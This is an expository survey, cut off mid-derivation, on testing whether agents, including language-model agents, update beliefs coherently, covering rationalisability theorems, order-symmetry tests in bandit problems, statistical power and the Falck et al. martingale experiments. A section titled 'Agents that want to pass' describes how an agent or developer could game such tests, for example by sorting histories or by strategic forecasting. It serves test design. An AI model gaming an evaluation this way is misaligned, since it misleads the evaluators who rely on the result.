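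De Oliveira and Lamba prove that an observer cannot rationalise a sequence if and only if a single deviation rule gives a higher payoff than the sequence in every state, without reducing the payoff of any other sequence in any state. If such a rule exists, an agent that sometimes takes the sequence would do better by following the rule, whatever it knows. Conversely, if no prior and information process justify the sequence, then each combination of the two allows some improvement, though perhaps a different one. A version of the minimax theorem shows that a single rule, possibly involving random choices, is an improvement for every combination. A computer can find this rule by linear programming.

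Their other main example concerns a firm choosing between technologies X and Y. It can choose now or wait, in which case its payoff shrinks by a discount factor δ:

| Better technology | X now | Y now | Wait, then X | Wait, then Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 3 | 5δ | 3δ |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 3δ | 5δ |

Waiting earns the firm at most 5δ. Tossing a fair coin between X and Y now gives an expected payoff of 4 whichever technology is better, so waiting is irrational whenever δ is below 4/5, no matter what the firm knows or expects to learn. Choosing either technology outright guarantees only 3, which rules out waiting only when δ is below 3/5. When δ is at least 4/5, waiting could be optimal for a firm that initially thinks X and Y are equally likely to be better and expects to learn which one is by the next period.

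These conclusions depend on the firm's attitude to risk. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that greater risk aversion can only expand the set of sequences that an observer can rationalise. For example, if the payoffs are amounts of money and the firm values an amount s at √s, the coin toss is less attractive and waiting becomes defensible once δ reaches about 0.79.

The theorem tests optimal choice and Bayesian updating together, but most of its restrictions on behaviour come from optimal choice. De Oliveira and Lamba note that an agent whose beliefs violate the martingale property could produce the same sequences as a Bayesian, provided the two agree about which states are impossible. Molavi reaches a similar conclusion about beliefs.

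In a plain bandit problem, any sequence of choices passes even this test. Before each choice, the agent might have received strong but possibly misleading private evidence that the chosen arm would succeed and the others would fail. To get a usable test, an experimenter has to add an option that is never worth taking. Suppose the news program knows that its last visitor would click on exactly one of the two headlines. It can show one, for a prize of 1 if the visitor clicks, or take a safe payment of 0.4. Choosing a headline by coin toss gives an expected prize of 0.5 whatever else the program knows, so a program that maximises its expected prize should never take the payment.

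### What a population adds

A single sequence can show only whether a pattern of behaviour is possible, while data on many agents can also show whether the pattern is too common. For example, no information process could lead *every* CEO to invest and then pull back, because a CEO who knew they would pull back would not invest in the first place.

The highest share that an observer can rationalise is two-thirds. To see why, compare the CEOs' choices with the rule "never invest". Each CEO who would have pulled back gains 1, and each who would have invested twice loses at most 2. If no one stays out and a share γ pulls back, the average gain is at least

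$$\gamma\cdot 1-(1-\gamma)\cdot 2=3\gamma-2$$

This is positive when γ is above 2/3, so the CEOs would be better off following the rule. (CEOs who stay out neither gain nor lose, so including them can't raise the limit.)

A share of exactly 2/3 is possible. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be good or bad and the CEOs learn nothing before the first investment. Before the second, two-thirds of the CEOs in good conditions get good news, and everyone else gets bad news. A CEO with bad news thinks conditions are good with probability 1/4 and is indifferent about pulling back. The initial investment has an expected value of zero, so making it is also optimal.

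In the technology example, every firm may wait once δ reaches 4/5. But the share of firms that wait and then choose X can't exceed

$$3-\frac{2}{\delta}$$

and the same limit applies to Y. (The paper's introduction describes this as a limit on waiting of any kind, but the derivation in its appendix is for one technology.) Firms wait to find out which technology is better, and if nearly all of them chose X in the end, they would have learned too little to justify the delay.

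At δ = 0.9, for example, the limit is 7/9. To see why, suppose the firms deviate by choosing now instead of waiting, and pick X with probability 0.95. Whichever technology is better, each firm that would have chosen X after waiting gains 0.4 on average, while each that would have chosen Y loses at most 1.4. The total gain exceeds the total loss if more than 7/9 of these firms would have chosen X.

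An observer can also work backwards from firms' choices to estimate how much firms lose by waiting. If 70% of firms wait and then choose X, δ must be at least 2/2.3, or about 0.87. An observer who also records which technology was better for each firm has a stronger test, because they can calculate the average gain from a deviation instead of assuming the worst case.

These population limits require the agents to have the same payoffs and to receive their signals independently, but their information processes can differ. Independence matters because a single public announcement could mislead everyone at once. If all the CEOs heard the same good news and later the same bad news, they might all reasonably invest and then pull back.

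The limits also assume that the agents' beliefs about how states and signals arise match the true frequencies. If every CEO started out too optimistic about the project, far more than two-thirds might have to pull back, and each might still be coherent. This is a serious problem for tests on copies of one AI model, because their shared training is likely to give them the same mistaken expectations. The test for a single sequence doesn't need this assumption, since it checks only whether some beliefs would justify the actions.

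### When the agent's choices determine what it learns

De Oliveira and Lamba assume that the agent's actions don't affect the signals it receives. In a bandit problem, what the agent sees depends on which arm it pulls, so a test built on this assumption could wrongly classify sensible exploration as incoherent.

Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, extend the theorem to information that depends on past actions. They give an example with two periods, two states and three actions:

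| State | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent adds up its payoffs from the two periods. Suppose it chooses left and then centre. If its information doesn't depend on its actions, it would do better to start by tossing a coin between centre and right, which has an expected payoff of 1/2 in either state. It could still make the same choice in the second period.

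But suppose that the agent learns the state if it goes left, and otherwise learns nothing until the end, not even its own payoff. Going left then earns 0 in the first period and 1 in the second. If the agent thinks the states are equally likely, guessing in both periods earns an average of 1/2 per period, which also totals 1. Going left is therefore optimal, but tied with guessing. With a third period, going left would be strictly better, earning a total of 2 compared with 3/2 for guessing.

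To rule out a sequence in this setting, the observer needs a deviation that is better for the agent even if deviating loses it information. The deviation must improve on the sequence in every state, whenever the agent first deviates and whatever signals would have followed. It must also never make the agent worse off if the agent would have taken some other sequence. Makris and Renou prove that an observer can't rationalise a sequence if and only if such a deviation exists. Fewer sequences fail this test, because any action that looks bad might have been an experiment. De Oliveira and Lamba say that similar extensions of their population results remain open.

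Makris and Renou's condition is more lenient than necessary for an ordinary bandit problem. It allows actions to reveal any information, whereas pulling an arm reveals only that arm's outcome. An experimenter who designed the problem knows this and can apply a stricter test. In the example with the safe payment of 0.4, the experimenter can offer the payment in the last round, when the agent has no use for further information.

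### Several agents who learn from the same evidence

So far the observer has needed to know the agent's payoffs. Deb and Renou (2021), in *Dynamic Choice and Common Learning*, drop this requirement and assume that several agents see the same evidence and share the same beliefs. Their basic model has two states and two options, and each agent prefers the option that matches the state. Agents may differ in how much payoff they lose from each kind of mistake, so each has its own threshold and chooses option x when the shared probability of the state matching x is above that threshold.

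An observer can explain the agents' choices in this way if and only if no two agents make opposite choices in one period and both switch in another. Suppose agent i chooses x on Monday and y on Tuesday, while agent j chooses y on Monday and x on Tuesday. The shared belief would have to fall below i's threshold between the two days and also rise above j's, which is impossible.

Deb and Renou apply this to discrimination in hiring. Two employers read the same six applications and decide whom to interview:

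| Applicant | Employer 1 | Employer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Man 2 | Yes | No |
| Man 3 | No | No |
| Woman 1 | No | No |
| Woman 2 | No | Yes |
| Woman 3 | Yes | Yes |

Employer 1 accepts Man 2 and rejects Woman 2, while Employer 2 does the reverse, so the full set of decisions doesn't fit the model. The decisions about men fit on their own, as do those about women. One explanation is that the employers share beliefs but apply different thresholds to men and women, with Employer 1 less demanding than Employer 2 with men and more demanding with women.

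The test does not show whether the agents follow Bayes' rule because, as Deb and Renou point out, agents could update by any method and still pass as long as they have the same beliefs. The test also depends on the agents sharing the same evidence. If they may have unrestricted private signals, an observer can explain any set of choices, as in Molavi's theorem.

Deb and Renou find a middle case in which each agent receives its own signal, and the signals all point in the same direction but may differ in strength. If the state doesn't change, the observer can explain every pattern except a swap between two consecutive periods. If the state can change, the observer can explain every pattern.

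Two AI agents playing the same bandit problem normally see different evidence once they choose different arms. An experimenter can instead give both the same written history and offer each a last-round choice between arm A and a fixed sum of money. Differences in risk aversion could make one agent choose A more often than the other, but they couldn't reverse which agent chooses A more often from one history to another. Such a reversal would show that the agents interpret the evidence differently, but not whether either is incoherent, or which one.

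### Controlling what an AI agent sees

Researchers who study people can rarely be sure that nothing outside the experiment has influenced their subjects between two rounds. With a language-model agent, an experimenter can write everything that enters the context (the text the model receives), switch off search and other tools, and clear any saved memory. The history is then the only new evidence, so private information can't explain a failed symmetry test. If the agent needs side information, such as where each visitor came from, the experimenter can record it as part of each outcome and keep the two together when permuting the history.

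Full control also allows a direct check of Bayes' rule. Molavi shows that if the observer can learn the agent's beliefs about everything relevant, including the signals it might receive, each posterior must be the prior conditioned on some event. In a bandit problem, that event is the history. The experimenter can have the agent bet on whole histories before the first round, then show a fresh copy of the agent part of a history and measure the copy's belief about what comes next. If the agent initially gives a first click on A a probability of 1/2 and two clicks in a row a probability of 1/3, then after the first click it must give the second a probability of 2/3. This check doesn't require exchangeability, so even the halfway learner could pass it.

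Even when the experimenter fully controls the context, copies of a model may disagree because they reason differently about the same history. An observer can mistake these differences for a private signal, although they bring no new evidence about the arms. The experimenter can reduce the problem by restarting the agent many times and averaging over the runs.

Knowledge that a model acquired from its training data is harder to deal with, although much of it doesn't invalidate the symmetry test. A model trained on thousands of headlines may strongly expect one kind to draw more clicks, but that expectation is part of its prior, and the test allows any exchangeable prior. The model has the same knowledge when it is given the original history and the permuted one, so that knowledge alone can't explain a difference in its behaviour between the two.

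A coherent agent can fail the test if it knows something about particular rounds. For example, if the experimenter takes the outcomes from a published log that the model has memorised, the model may know that the third visitor clicked. Its beliefs about the third round then differ from its beliefs about the others. The experimenter can avoid this by generating new outcomes at random.

The model may also have learned that real headlines get fewer clicks over time, and so doubt the experimenter's statement that the click rates are fixed. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) separates Bayesian updating from complete trust in what an agent is told about its signals. For example, an agent might be told that a tip is right 80% of the time but think there is an even chance that the tip is noise. If its belief starts at 0.5, an encouraging tip should raise it only to 0.65.

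Distrust of this kind doesn't break exchangeability if the agent applies it equally to every round, but doubt about whether the rates are fixed does. To look for such doubt, a tester can run the same histories twice, once with headlines and once with arms that have meaningless names and produce results by a stated random draw. If the agent is sensitive to order only in the version with headlines, the cause is more likely to be what it learned about news in training than a general failure to update coherently.

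## How often the symmetry test errs

A coherent agent that believes its environment is stable should make the same next choice after a history and after a reordering of it. An experimenter can test this without measuring beliefs, by giving each history to many fresh copies of the agent and comparing how often the copies make each choice. The test can err by passing an incoherent agent or failing a coherent one.

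### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the news program's choices are partly random. In a last-round choice between headline A and a lottery, it chooses A 50% of the time after success-success-failure and 60% of the time after failure-success-success. With twenty runs of each, chance could easily hide this difference or reverse it. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of runs n needed after each history to tell a proportion p₁ from a proportion p₂:

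$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an agent that chooses the same way after both histories will fail the test one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power, the probability that the test detects a real difference, at 80%.

The experimenter needs about 390 runs per history to tell 50% from 60%. (MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from a Cambridge research unit, gives 389.) Telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Large differences take far fewer runs, and 40 per history are enough to tell 50% from 80%.

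How clearly an agent's choices show a difference in belief depends on how noisy those choices are. The halfway learner gives A a 7/16 chance of success after one of these orders and 13/16 after the other. If it chooses between A and a 60% lottery by the logit model with a noise level of 0.3, it picks A 37% of the time after the first order and 67% after the second, and about 42 runs per history are enough to detect the difference. A learner with a slight bias towards recent results might hold beliefs of 58% and 62%. Detecting that difference would take about 3,500 runs per history at the same noise level, but only about 100 at a noise level of 0.05.

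A pass means little unless the experimenter reports how large a difference the test could have detected. The test misses a five-point difference about 70% of the time with 390 runs per history, but it would detect differences too small to matter if there were hundreds of thousands of runs. Hickey and colleagues warn of both problems in clinical trials, where researchers must decide beforehand what size of effect they care about.

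### Testing many orders at once

The history in the news-site log, with two clicks and one failure on A, and one failure on B, has 12 possible orders, which make 66 pairs to compare. If the experimenter tests every pair at the 5% level, a coherent agent will produce about three false alarms on average. Dividing the significance level by 66 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but telling 50% from 60% then takes about 875 runs per order instead of about 390. A single test of whether the agent chooses A equally often after all 12 orders also avoids the problem, but it doesn't show which orders differ.

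False alarms also become more common if the experimenter keeps adding runs until the result is significant. More than 55% of psychologists admitted to doing something like this in a survey cited by Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021) in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*. Turner and colleagues give a test that stays valid no matter when the experimenter stops. It uses E-variables, which are non-negative scores whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no real difference.

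For example, the experimenter can run the agent once after each order and keep a score that starts at 1. After each pair of runs, they multiply the score by 1.44 if the agent chooses A only after failure-success-success, by 0.64 if it chooses A only after success-success-failure, and by 0.96 if it makes the same choice both times. If the order makes no difference, the factor averages at most 1, however often the agent chooses A, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The experimenter can therefore check the score after every pair and conclude that the agent fails the test as soon as it reaches 20. If the agent chooses A 60% of the time after failure-success-success and 40% after success-success-failure, this takes about 80 pairs on average.

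The experimenter has to fix the factors before seeing the runs they apply to, but can carry the score over from one pair of histories to the next. This makes it convenient to search many orders for one that the agent handles differently.

### Why one ordinary run is weak evidence

All of this requires restarts, because an ordinary log contains a single history and none of its permutations.

A permutation test shuffles the log and checks whether the real order looks unusual among the shuffled ones. An ordinary permutation test treats all the orders as equally likely, so it fails when choices depend on past outcomes, as Nair and Janson (2023) explain in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*. Suppose a program picks its first headline by tossing a coin. After a click it repeats the headline with probability 0.9, and after a failure it switches with probability 0.9. Even if the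 click rates never change, the log (B, no click; A, click) is nine times as likely as (A, click; B, no click), because the program usually switches after a failure and rarely after a click.

Nair and Janson correct for this by weighting each shuffled log by the probability that the program would have made those choices. Their method can test whether the click rates changed over time, but the analyst must know the program's choice rule. The owner of the news site wrote the program and can use the method to learn about readers, but it doesn't help an outsider who is trying to work out the choice rule.

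An outsider with a single run can still test a hypothesis about the agent if it gives the probability of each action after each history. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) describes such a test. In its illustration, the hypothesis gave an agent's five actual choices probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The algorithm uses the hypothesis to simulate many sequences of choices, then checks whether the real sequence scores unusually badly compared with them.

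An observer could use Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's method to reject, for example, a Bayesian with a uniform prior, a discount factor of 0.9 and a known amount of noise. But this would not rule out Bayesians with other combinations of prior, discount factor and noise level. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also note that their method never probes the agent, which can be a drawback. It provides no evidence about histories that the run didn't reach.

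Written histories solve these problems but create another, because they contain actions that the agent might not have taken. A language model that reads "you showed B three times in a row" may conclude that someone else made those choices for a reason. That person seems to have settled on A if the history starts with B and then sticks to A, but to have given up on A if the same pairs appear with B at the end. A coherent agent could treat this as evidence and so respond to the order. The experimenter can guard against this inference by truthfully telling the agent that a random draw fixed the sequence of arms in advance.

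### Incoherent agents that pass

An agent that chooses without randomness gives the same answer in every run, so repeating the comparison 390 times adds nothing. Its beliefs may differ a lot between the two orders, but its choices differ only if the lottery's chance of winning lies between those beliefs. An experimenter who picks that chance at random between 0 and 1 catches the halfway learner three times in eight, and an agent whose beliefs are four points apart only once in 25. It is better to try 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%, which takes 38 choices for the two orders and reveals any gap wider than five points. A little randomness in the agent helps, because its choice frequencies then shift even when the lottery's chance isn't between the two beliefs.

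An agent that tosses a coin for every choice fails the test only at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, whatever lottery the experimenter offers. The experimenter can identify such an agent by comparing its choices across lotteries. An agent with any belief about A should take a 99% lottery more often than a 1% lottery, but a coin-tosser takes both about equally often.

Other agents respond sensibly to evidence and ignore its order, but have no beliefs that could be coherent. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms, a well-known family of rules for bandit problems, give each arm a score and choose the arm with the highest. A common version uses

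$$\text{score}=\frac{s}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where s is the arm's number of successes, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried it, and t is the total number of rounds so far. The second term is a bonus for arms it has tried less often. In the news-site log, A has two clicks from three visitors and B has none from one. A scores 0.67 + 0.96 = 1.63 and B scores 0 + 1.67 = 1.67, so the algorithm shows B next. It would do the same after all 12 orders, because the formula uses only counts.

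These scores aren't probabilities, so the other half of the symmetry condition, which compares the probabilities of whole histories, cannot be applied. If an experimenter made the algorithm score bets in the same way, it would favour A over any lottery, even one with a 99% chance of winning. It would also favour a bet that the visitor will *not* click on A, at 0.33 + 0.96 = 1.29, over any lottery. No single probability for a click could explain both preferences.

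### Coherent agents that fail

Piermont and Teper say that testing for exchangeability amounts to assuming that the agent attaches no special importance to when an outcome occurred. But a Bayesian who thinks the environment drifts has good reason to consider timing, because older outcomes are less informative about the next one.

Suppose a headline is either hot, with a click rate of 3/4, or cold, with a click rate of 1/4. It is equally likely to start in either state, and it changes state between one visitor and the next with probability 0.1. A Bayesian agent that knows this first applies Bayes' rule to the latest outcome, which gives a probability h that the headline was hot for that visitor. It then accounts for a possible change of state, so the probability that the headline is hot for the next visitor is 0.9h + 0.1(1−h), or 0.1 + 0.8h.

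| Order of outcomes | Hot for visitor 2 | Hot for visitor 3 | Hot for visitor 4 | Visitor 4 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success, failure | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 53% |
| Failure, success, success | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 61% |

Without drift, the last figure would be 62.5% in both rows. With drift, the Bayesian takes a 57% lottery after the first row's outcomes and chooses the headline after the second's. These two choices fail the symmetry test, but neither is a mistake, because the order of the outcomes matters in this environment.

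The Bayesian gives success-success-failure and failure-success-success the same probability, 0.105, because each is the other in reverse and this kind of drift looks the same forwards and backwards. An observer who compared only these two orders would miss the failure of exchangeability. Success-failure-success has a probability of 0.095, so an observer who also checked that order would detect the failure.

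A failed test therefore rules out only a Bayesian who believes the environment is stable. Any prediction rule for one arm is Bayesian under some prior over sequences, so no pattern of order effects on a single arm can prove that the agent is incoherent. But the observer can test a particular model of drift. For example, if an agent's beliefs are 53% and 61% after the two orders in the table, the hot-and-cold model predicts a belief of 58% after success-failure-success.

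Comparing headlines gives another check. Suppose each headline drifts in this way, independently of the other. A Bayesian then becomes less sure of what it learned about A while it is showing B. Its probability of a click on A is 58% after (A, click; B, no click) and 60% after (B, no click; A, click). The halfway learner's estimate is 75% both times, because it changes its estimate for A only when it shows A. The order of A's results affects its estimate but how long ago they occurred does not, which makes sense only if a headline's click rate stays fixed while the headline isn't being shown.

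False alarms can also come from how the experimenter presents the choice. Some agents favour a particular label or position, and researchers have measured such preferences in language models. Suppose an agent picks whichever arm comes first in the list 60% of the time, regardless of the evidence. If the experimenter lists A first after the original history and B first after the permuted one, the agent will choose A 60% of the time in one case and 40% in the other. This difference has nothing to do with belief, but by the MRC CBU table, 99 runs per history are enough to detect it with 80% power.

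To prevent this, the experimenter can counterbalance the runs after each history by listing A first in half of them and swapping the arms' names in half. An agent may also tend to repeat the last arm it read about. Permuting only the earlier rounds, so that both histories end with the same pair, keeps this tendency from making the agent's choices differ between them.

### Agents that want to pass

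A developer can make any agent pass the choice comparison by sorting each history into a standard order before the agent reads it. An agent that follows a senseless rule, such as showing A whenever the total number of clicks is even, would then still pass. Bets on whole histories are harder to game this way, because sorting doesn't make an agent's probabilities for different orders match.

Economists have studied a related problem in which a forecaster knows how a tester will judge its forecasts and wants to pass. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls this literature "strategic hypothesis testing". These tests concern accuracy, because the tester wants to know whether the forecaster is informed about the data-generating process. But the results depend on what kind of data the tester has, which also matters for tests of coherence.

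Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple example. Each period brings a success or a failure, and the forecaster states the probability of success beforehand. The tester checks only that the average forecast ends up close to the share of successes. A forecaster who knows nothing can start with 0.5, then forecast 1 whenever past forecasts have been too low on average and 0 whenever they have been too high. The forecasts then always add up to within half a success of the true total, so after 100 periods the average forecast differs from the share of successes by only half a percentage point.

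In effect, this forecaster always predicts with certainty that the latest outcome will repeat. If successes and failures alternate, it is wrong in every period after the first, but it still passes the test.

A stricter test doesn't solve the problem. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an uninformed forecaster can pass any test that rarely rejects a forecaster who knows the true process and that uses only the forecasts and outcomes that have actually occurred. The uninformed forecaster can pass by choosing at random among complete theories of the process.

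The argument treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and nature. Whatever random process nature uses, a forecaster who knew it would probably pass the test by forecasting with it. By the minimax theorem, there must then be one random way of choosing forecasts that will probably pass whatever nature does.

*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) shows how easy it can be to pass a test without knowing anything about the events being forecast. A tester passes the forecaster if it gave the observed sequence a higher probability than a fixed benchmark did. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and spreads that sequence's probability over all the others. It then beats the benchmark unless that exact sequence occurs. With ten yes-or-no outcomes there are 1,024 possible sequences, so the forecaster passes with a probability of at least 99.9%.

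*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) proves that an uninformed forecaster can pass any finite test that rarely rejects the truth, even if the tester knows the process is exchangeable and requires forecasts to come from an exchangeable model. With infinite data, the forecasts and outcomes together are enough to test the forecaster. The long-run share of successes reveals which coin produced the outcomes, and the forecasts reveal the forecaster's whole prior over coins, so the tester can compare the two.

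Pomatto gives a general condition under which a finite test can work when the tester knows that the true process belongs to some class. A test exists if some prior over the class leads to forecasts very unlike those of any single member. The condition holds for independent tosses of one coin of unknown bias, because someone with a uniform prior over the bias changes their forecast after each toss, while someone who knows the bias never does. It fails for exchangeable processes, because an average of exchangeable processes is itself exchangeable.

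Testers can also relax their requirements. The economist Stewart shows that effective testing is generally possible if the tester has a prior over the possible processes and accepts a small probability, under that prior, of failing a true expert.

The exception most relevant to AI agents is a test that uses forecasts for histories that never occurred. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test that a forecaster who knows the truth passes with probability 1, and that an uninformed forecaster can't be sure of passing. The forecaster must provide a complete theory, which gives a forecast after every possible history. People seldom do this, but an experimenter can get many of these forecasts from a program by restarting it with different written histories. An agent that planned to tailor its answers to one sequence of events would then have to give forecasts for other sequences too.

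### Telling which of two agents knows more

Comparing two forecasters is easier than judging one. *On comparison of expert* (2017) derives an essentially unique way to rank them, based on the relative probabilities they gave to what happened. But in a bandit problem, the observer may have only the two agents' choices and the outcome of one of those choices.

Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, studies this situation with a decision-maker and an adviser. In each period both name an arm, but only the decision-maker's choice takes effect, and the observer sees only the outcome of that choice. One of the two knows everything the other knows and more, and the observer wants to find out which. The test compares the agents' information, not their coherence. Both agents in the model are Bayesian. Outside the model, a halfway learner with reliable private tips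 could know far more than a perfectly coherent agent without them.

If both agents simply name the arm that they think is best, the data may not reveal who knows more. In one of Babichenko's examples, a safe arm pays 2 and a risky arm pays 1 or 3, so the risky arm is better when its chance of paying 3 is above one half. The observer sees three patterns equally often:

| What the observer sees | Chance that the risky arm pays 3, if the adviser knows more | Chance that the risky arm pays 3, if the decision-maker knows more |
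|---|---|---|
| Both name the safe arm | 0 | 2/5 |
| Decision-maker safe, adviser risky | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| Both name the risky arm | 4/5 | 4/5 |

The accounts differ on who is right in the middle row, but no one sees what the risky arm would have paid because the decision-maker took the safe arm. In the bottom row, where the observer sees the risky arm's outcome, both accounts predict that it will pay 3 in 80% of cases.

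The observer can do better if both agents care only about winning the test. Babichenko focuses on scoring tests, which assign a score to each combination of choices and outcome and pick a winner from the long-run average. If the agents choose simultaneously, a scoring test can always identify the better-informed agent. With two arms, the test adds the observed payoff to the decision-maker's score when the two choices match and subtracts it when they differ. The decision-maker wins if the average score is zero or more.

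For example, suppose in each period one arm pays 3 and the other pays 1, and each arm is equally likely to be the better one. A decision-maker who doesn't know which is better can do no better than toss a coin. An adviser who knows can exploit this by always naming the worse arm. Half the time the decision-maker picks the better arm, so the choices differ and the decision-maker loses 3. The other half of the time, both choose the worse arm and the decision-maker gains 1. The decision-maker's average score is −1, so the adviser wins.

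If only the decision-maker knows which arm is better, they can guarantee an average of zero by choosing the better arm a quarter of the time. When the adviser names the better arm, the decision-maker gains 3 with probability 1/4 and loses 1 with probability 3/4. When the adviser names the worse arm, the decision-maker loses 3 with probability 1/4 and gains 1 with probability 3/4. Both cases average zero, and a tie counts as a win for the decision-maker. The test also works with a fixed number of periods, and its chance of error shrinks as that number grows.

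The test can reduce the decision-maker's earnings, because it rewards the decision-maker for winning this matching game rather than for earning well. If both agents know which arm pays 3 and which pays 1, the decision-maker picks the better arm only a quarter of the time in equilibrium. It then earns 1.5 per period on average, compared with 3 for always choosing the better arm and 2 for tossing a coin. Babichenko proves that with two arms, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed agent and guarantee more than half of what an earnings-maximising decision-maker would earn.

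No scoring test can reliably identify the better-informed agent if one agent chooses after seeing the other's choice. By a minimax argument like the one for forecasters, the second mover can at least tie without knowing anything. The test must therefore award ties to the first mover, who can then sometimes win despite knowing less.

There is an exception when one arm is safe, meaning its payoff is known, and the adviser speaks first. A decision-maker who takes the safe arm scores zero. One who takes the risky arm gains the amount by which the adviser's recommended arm was worse than the other, or loses the amount by which it was better. For example, if the adviser recommended a safe arm that pays 2 and the risky arm pays 3, taking the risky arm scores 1 point. A better-informed decision-maker can therefore expose bad advice by taking the risky arm whenever they can tell that the adviser recommended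 the worse arm. Otherwise, they can take the safe arm. The exception disappears if the decision-maker goes first, because an adviser who knows that the safe choice was a mistake cannot prove it.

When choices are simultaneous, an observer who isn't limited to scoring tests can avoid nearly all of the loss. Babichenko suggests running the matching game only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which make up 1% of the first 10,000 periods. In the other periods, the observer rewards good outcomes by letting them slightly influence who wins. The better-informed agent then wins with a probability as close to 1 as the observer likes, though not exactly 1.

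Asking both agents to forecast the payoff of the arm the decision-maker takes also works. The observer sees that payoff, and the agent with more information can forecast it with a smaller average squared error.

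## Experiments that reorder the evidence given to AI models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If its prompt lists the results of fifty visits as ones and zeros, the probabilities it gives "1" and "0" are its forecast for the fifty-first. An experimenter who can read these probabilities can test exchangeability directly, without lotteries or switch points. The forecasts rely on in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training.

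### Letting a model continue the data

In 2024, Falck and colleagues tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian by having models continue a series of observations. They gave a model n outcomes and had it generate more, one at a time, adding each to the prompt before asking for the next. Under an exchangeable model, every later outcome has the same probability, given the data so far:

$$P(x_{n+1}=x\mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)=P(x_{n+k}=x\mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)$$

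If a model has seen 50 visitors, for example, it must assign the same probability to a click by visitor 51 as to one by visitor 150. Its continuations should therefore contain, on average, the same share of clicks early and late. This is the martingale property, applied to data the model generates itself.

For most tasks, the researchers generated 200 continuations and calculated two statistics. One is the average outcome in the first half of a continuation minus the average in the second half. The other compares how closely each outcome is related to the next one and to one several places later. A model that tends to copy its last outcome would fail on the second statistic even if its average stayed the same.

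A wrong prior can't explain a failure, because the comparison doesn't use the true success rate. A model that was certain that 90% of visitors click, although the log showed 30%, would generate about 90% clicks in both halves of its continuations and pass. The two halves never match exactly in a finite sample, so Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure on a standard Bayesian model to see how large a difference chance produces. The prior chosen for that model hardly affects the result. In one set-up with 50 observations, replacing a uniform prior with one that expects a success rate of about 8% moved the limits on the difference expected by chance by roughly 0.0001.

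The models were Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, for some tests, GPT-4, all of which are now old. The prompts told them that the observations were independent draws from one distribution. (A model that disbelieved this and expected drift could fail and still be Bayesian.)

| Task | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no outcomes | Success rate of 30%, 50% or 70% | Mostly passed when the continuation was half as long as the data, but failed more often when it was twice as long |
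| Numbers | Normal distribution with variance 1 | In the main test, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on short continuations |
| Patient records in words | Disease in 70% of patients with a symptom and 30% of those without | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

GPT-4 was the main exception on the short yes-or-no continuations, failing at two of the three success rates. GPT-3.5 did better, and the larger GPT-3 model did better still. The researchers suggest that training to follow instructions may have made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at this task.

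Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The drift over long continuations is their weaker evidence, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will do so in about 22% of continuations of 25 outcomes and 63% of continuations of 100. An agent in a bandit problem sees a real outcome every round, so such drift would matter mainly if the agent planned by simulating many rounds ahead. The failures on short continuations of numbers and patient records are harder to attribute to accumulated errors.

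The researchers also checked whether the models became more certain as they saw more data. Each continuation implies a success rate, and the spread of these rates across continuations measures how unsure the model is. For a Bayesian, quadrupling the data roughly halves the spread. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. This check can catch learners that the first two statistics miss. The halfway learner passes both because it has the martingale property, but its continuations soon turn into nearly all successes or nearly all failures, so the spread of their success rates usually stays wide however much data it has seen.

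None of this measures how a model responds to the order of the evidence it is given. In the martingale tests, Falck and colleagues reshuffled the observed data before each continuation because a model that isn't exchangeable might react to a particular order. Their statistics therefore average over any such reactions.

### Putting a price on order

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models are not exact Bayesians but argue that a yes-or-no verdict is the wrong measure. They ask how much the order in which a model reads the evidence worsens its forecasts.

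They measure this with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A forecast of 50% for the actual outcome costs 1 bit, and a forecast of 25% costs 2. Suppose a Bayesian reference gives outcome y a probability b(y), and the model gives it q(y). If outcomes occur as the reference predicts, the model's expected extra loss, or regret, is

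$$KL(b\,\|\,q)=\sum_y b(y)\log\frac{b(y)}{q(y)}$$

Adding these terms over all the rounds gives the total regret.

Now let g be one order of the evidence, q_g the model's forecast after reading it in that order, and q̄ the average of these forecasts over all orders. For any outcome y,

$$\log\frac{b(y)}{q_g(y)}=\log\frac{b(y)}{\bar q(y)}+\log\frac{\bar q(y)}{q_g(y)}$$

Averaging both sides over orders, and over outcomes weighted by b, splits the regret in two:

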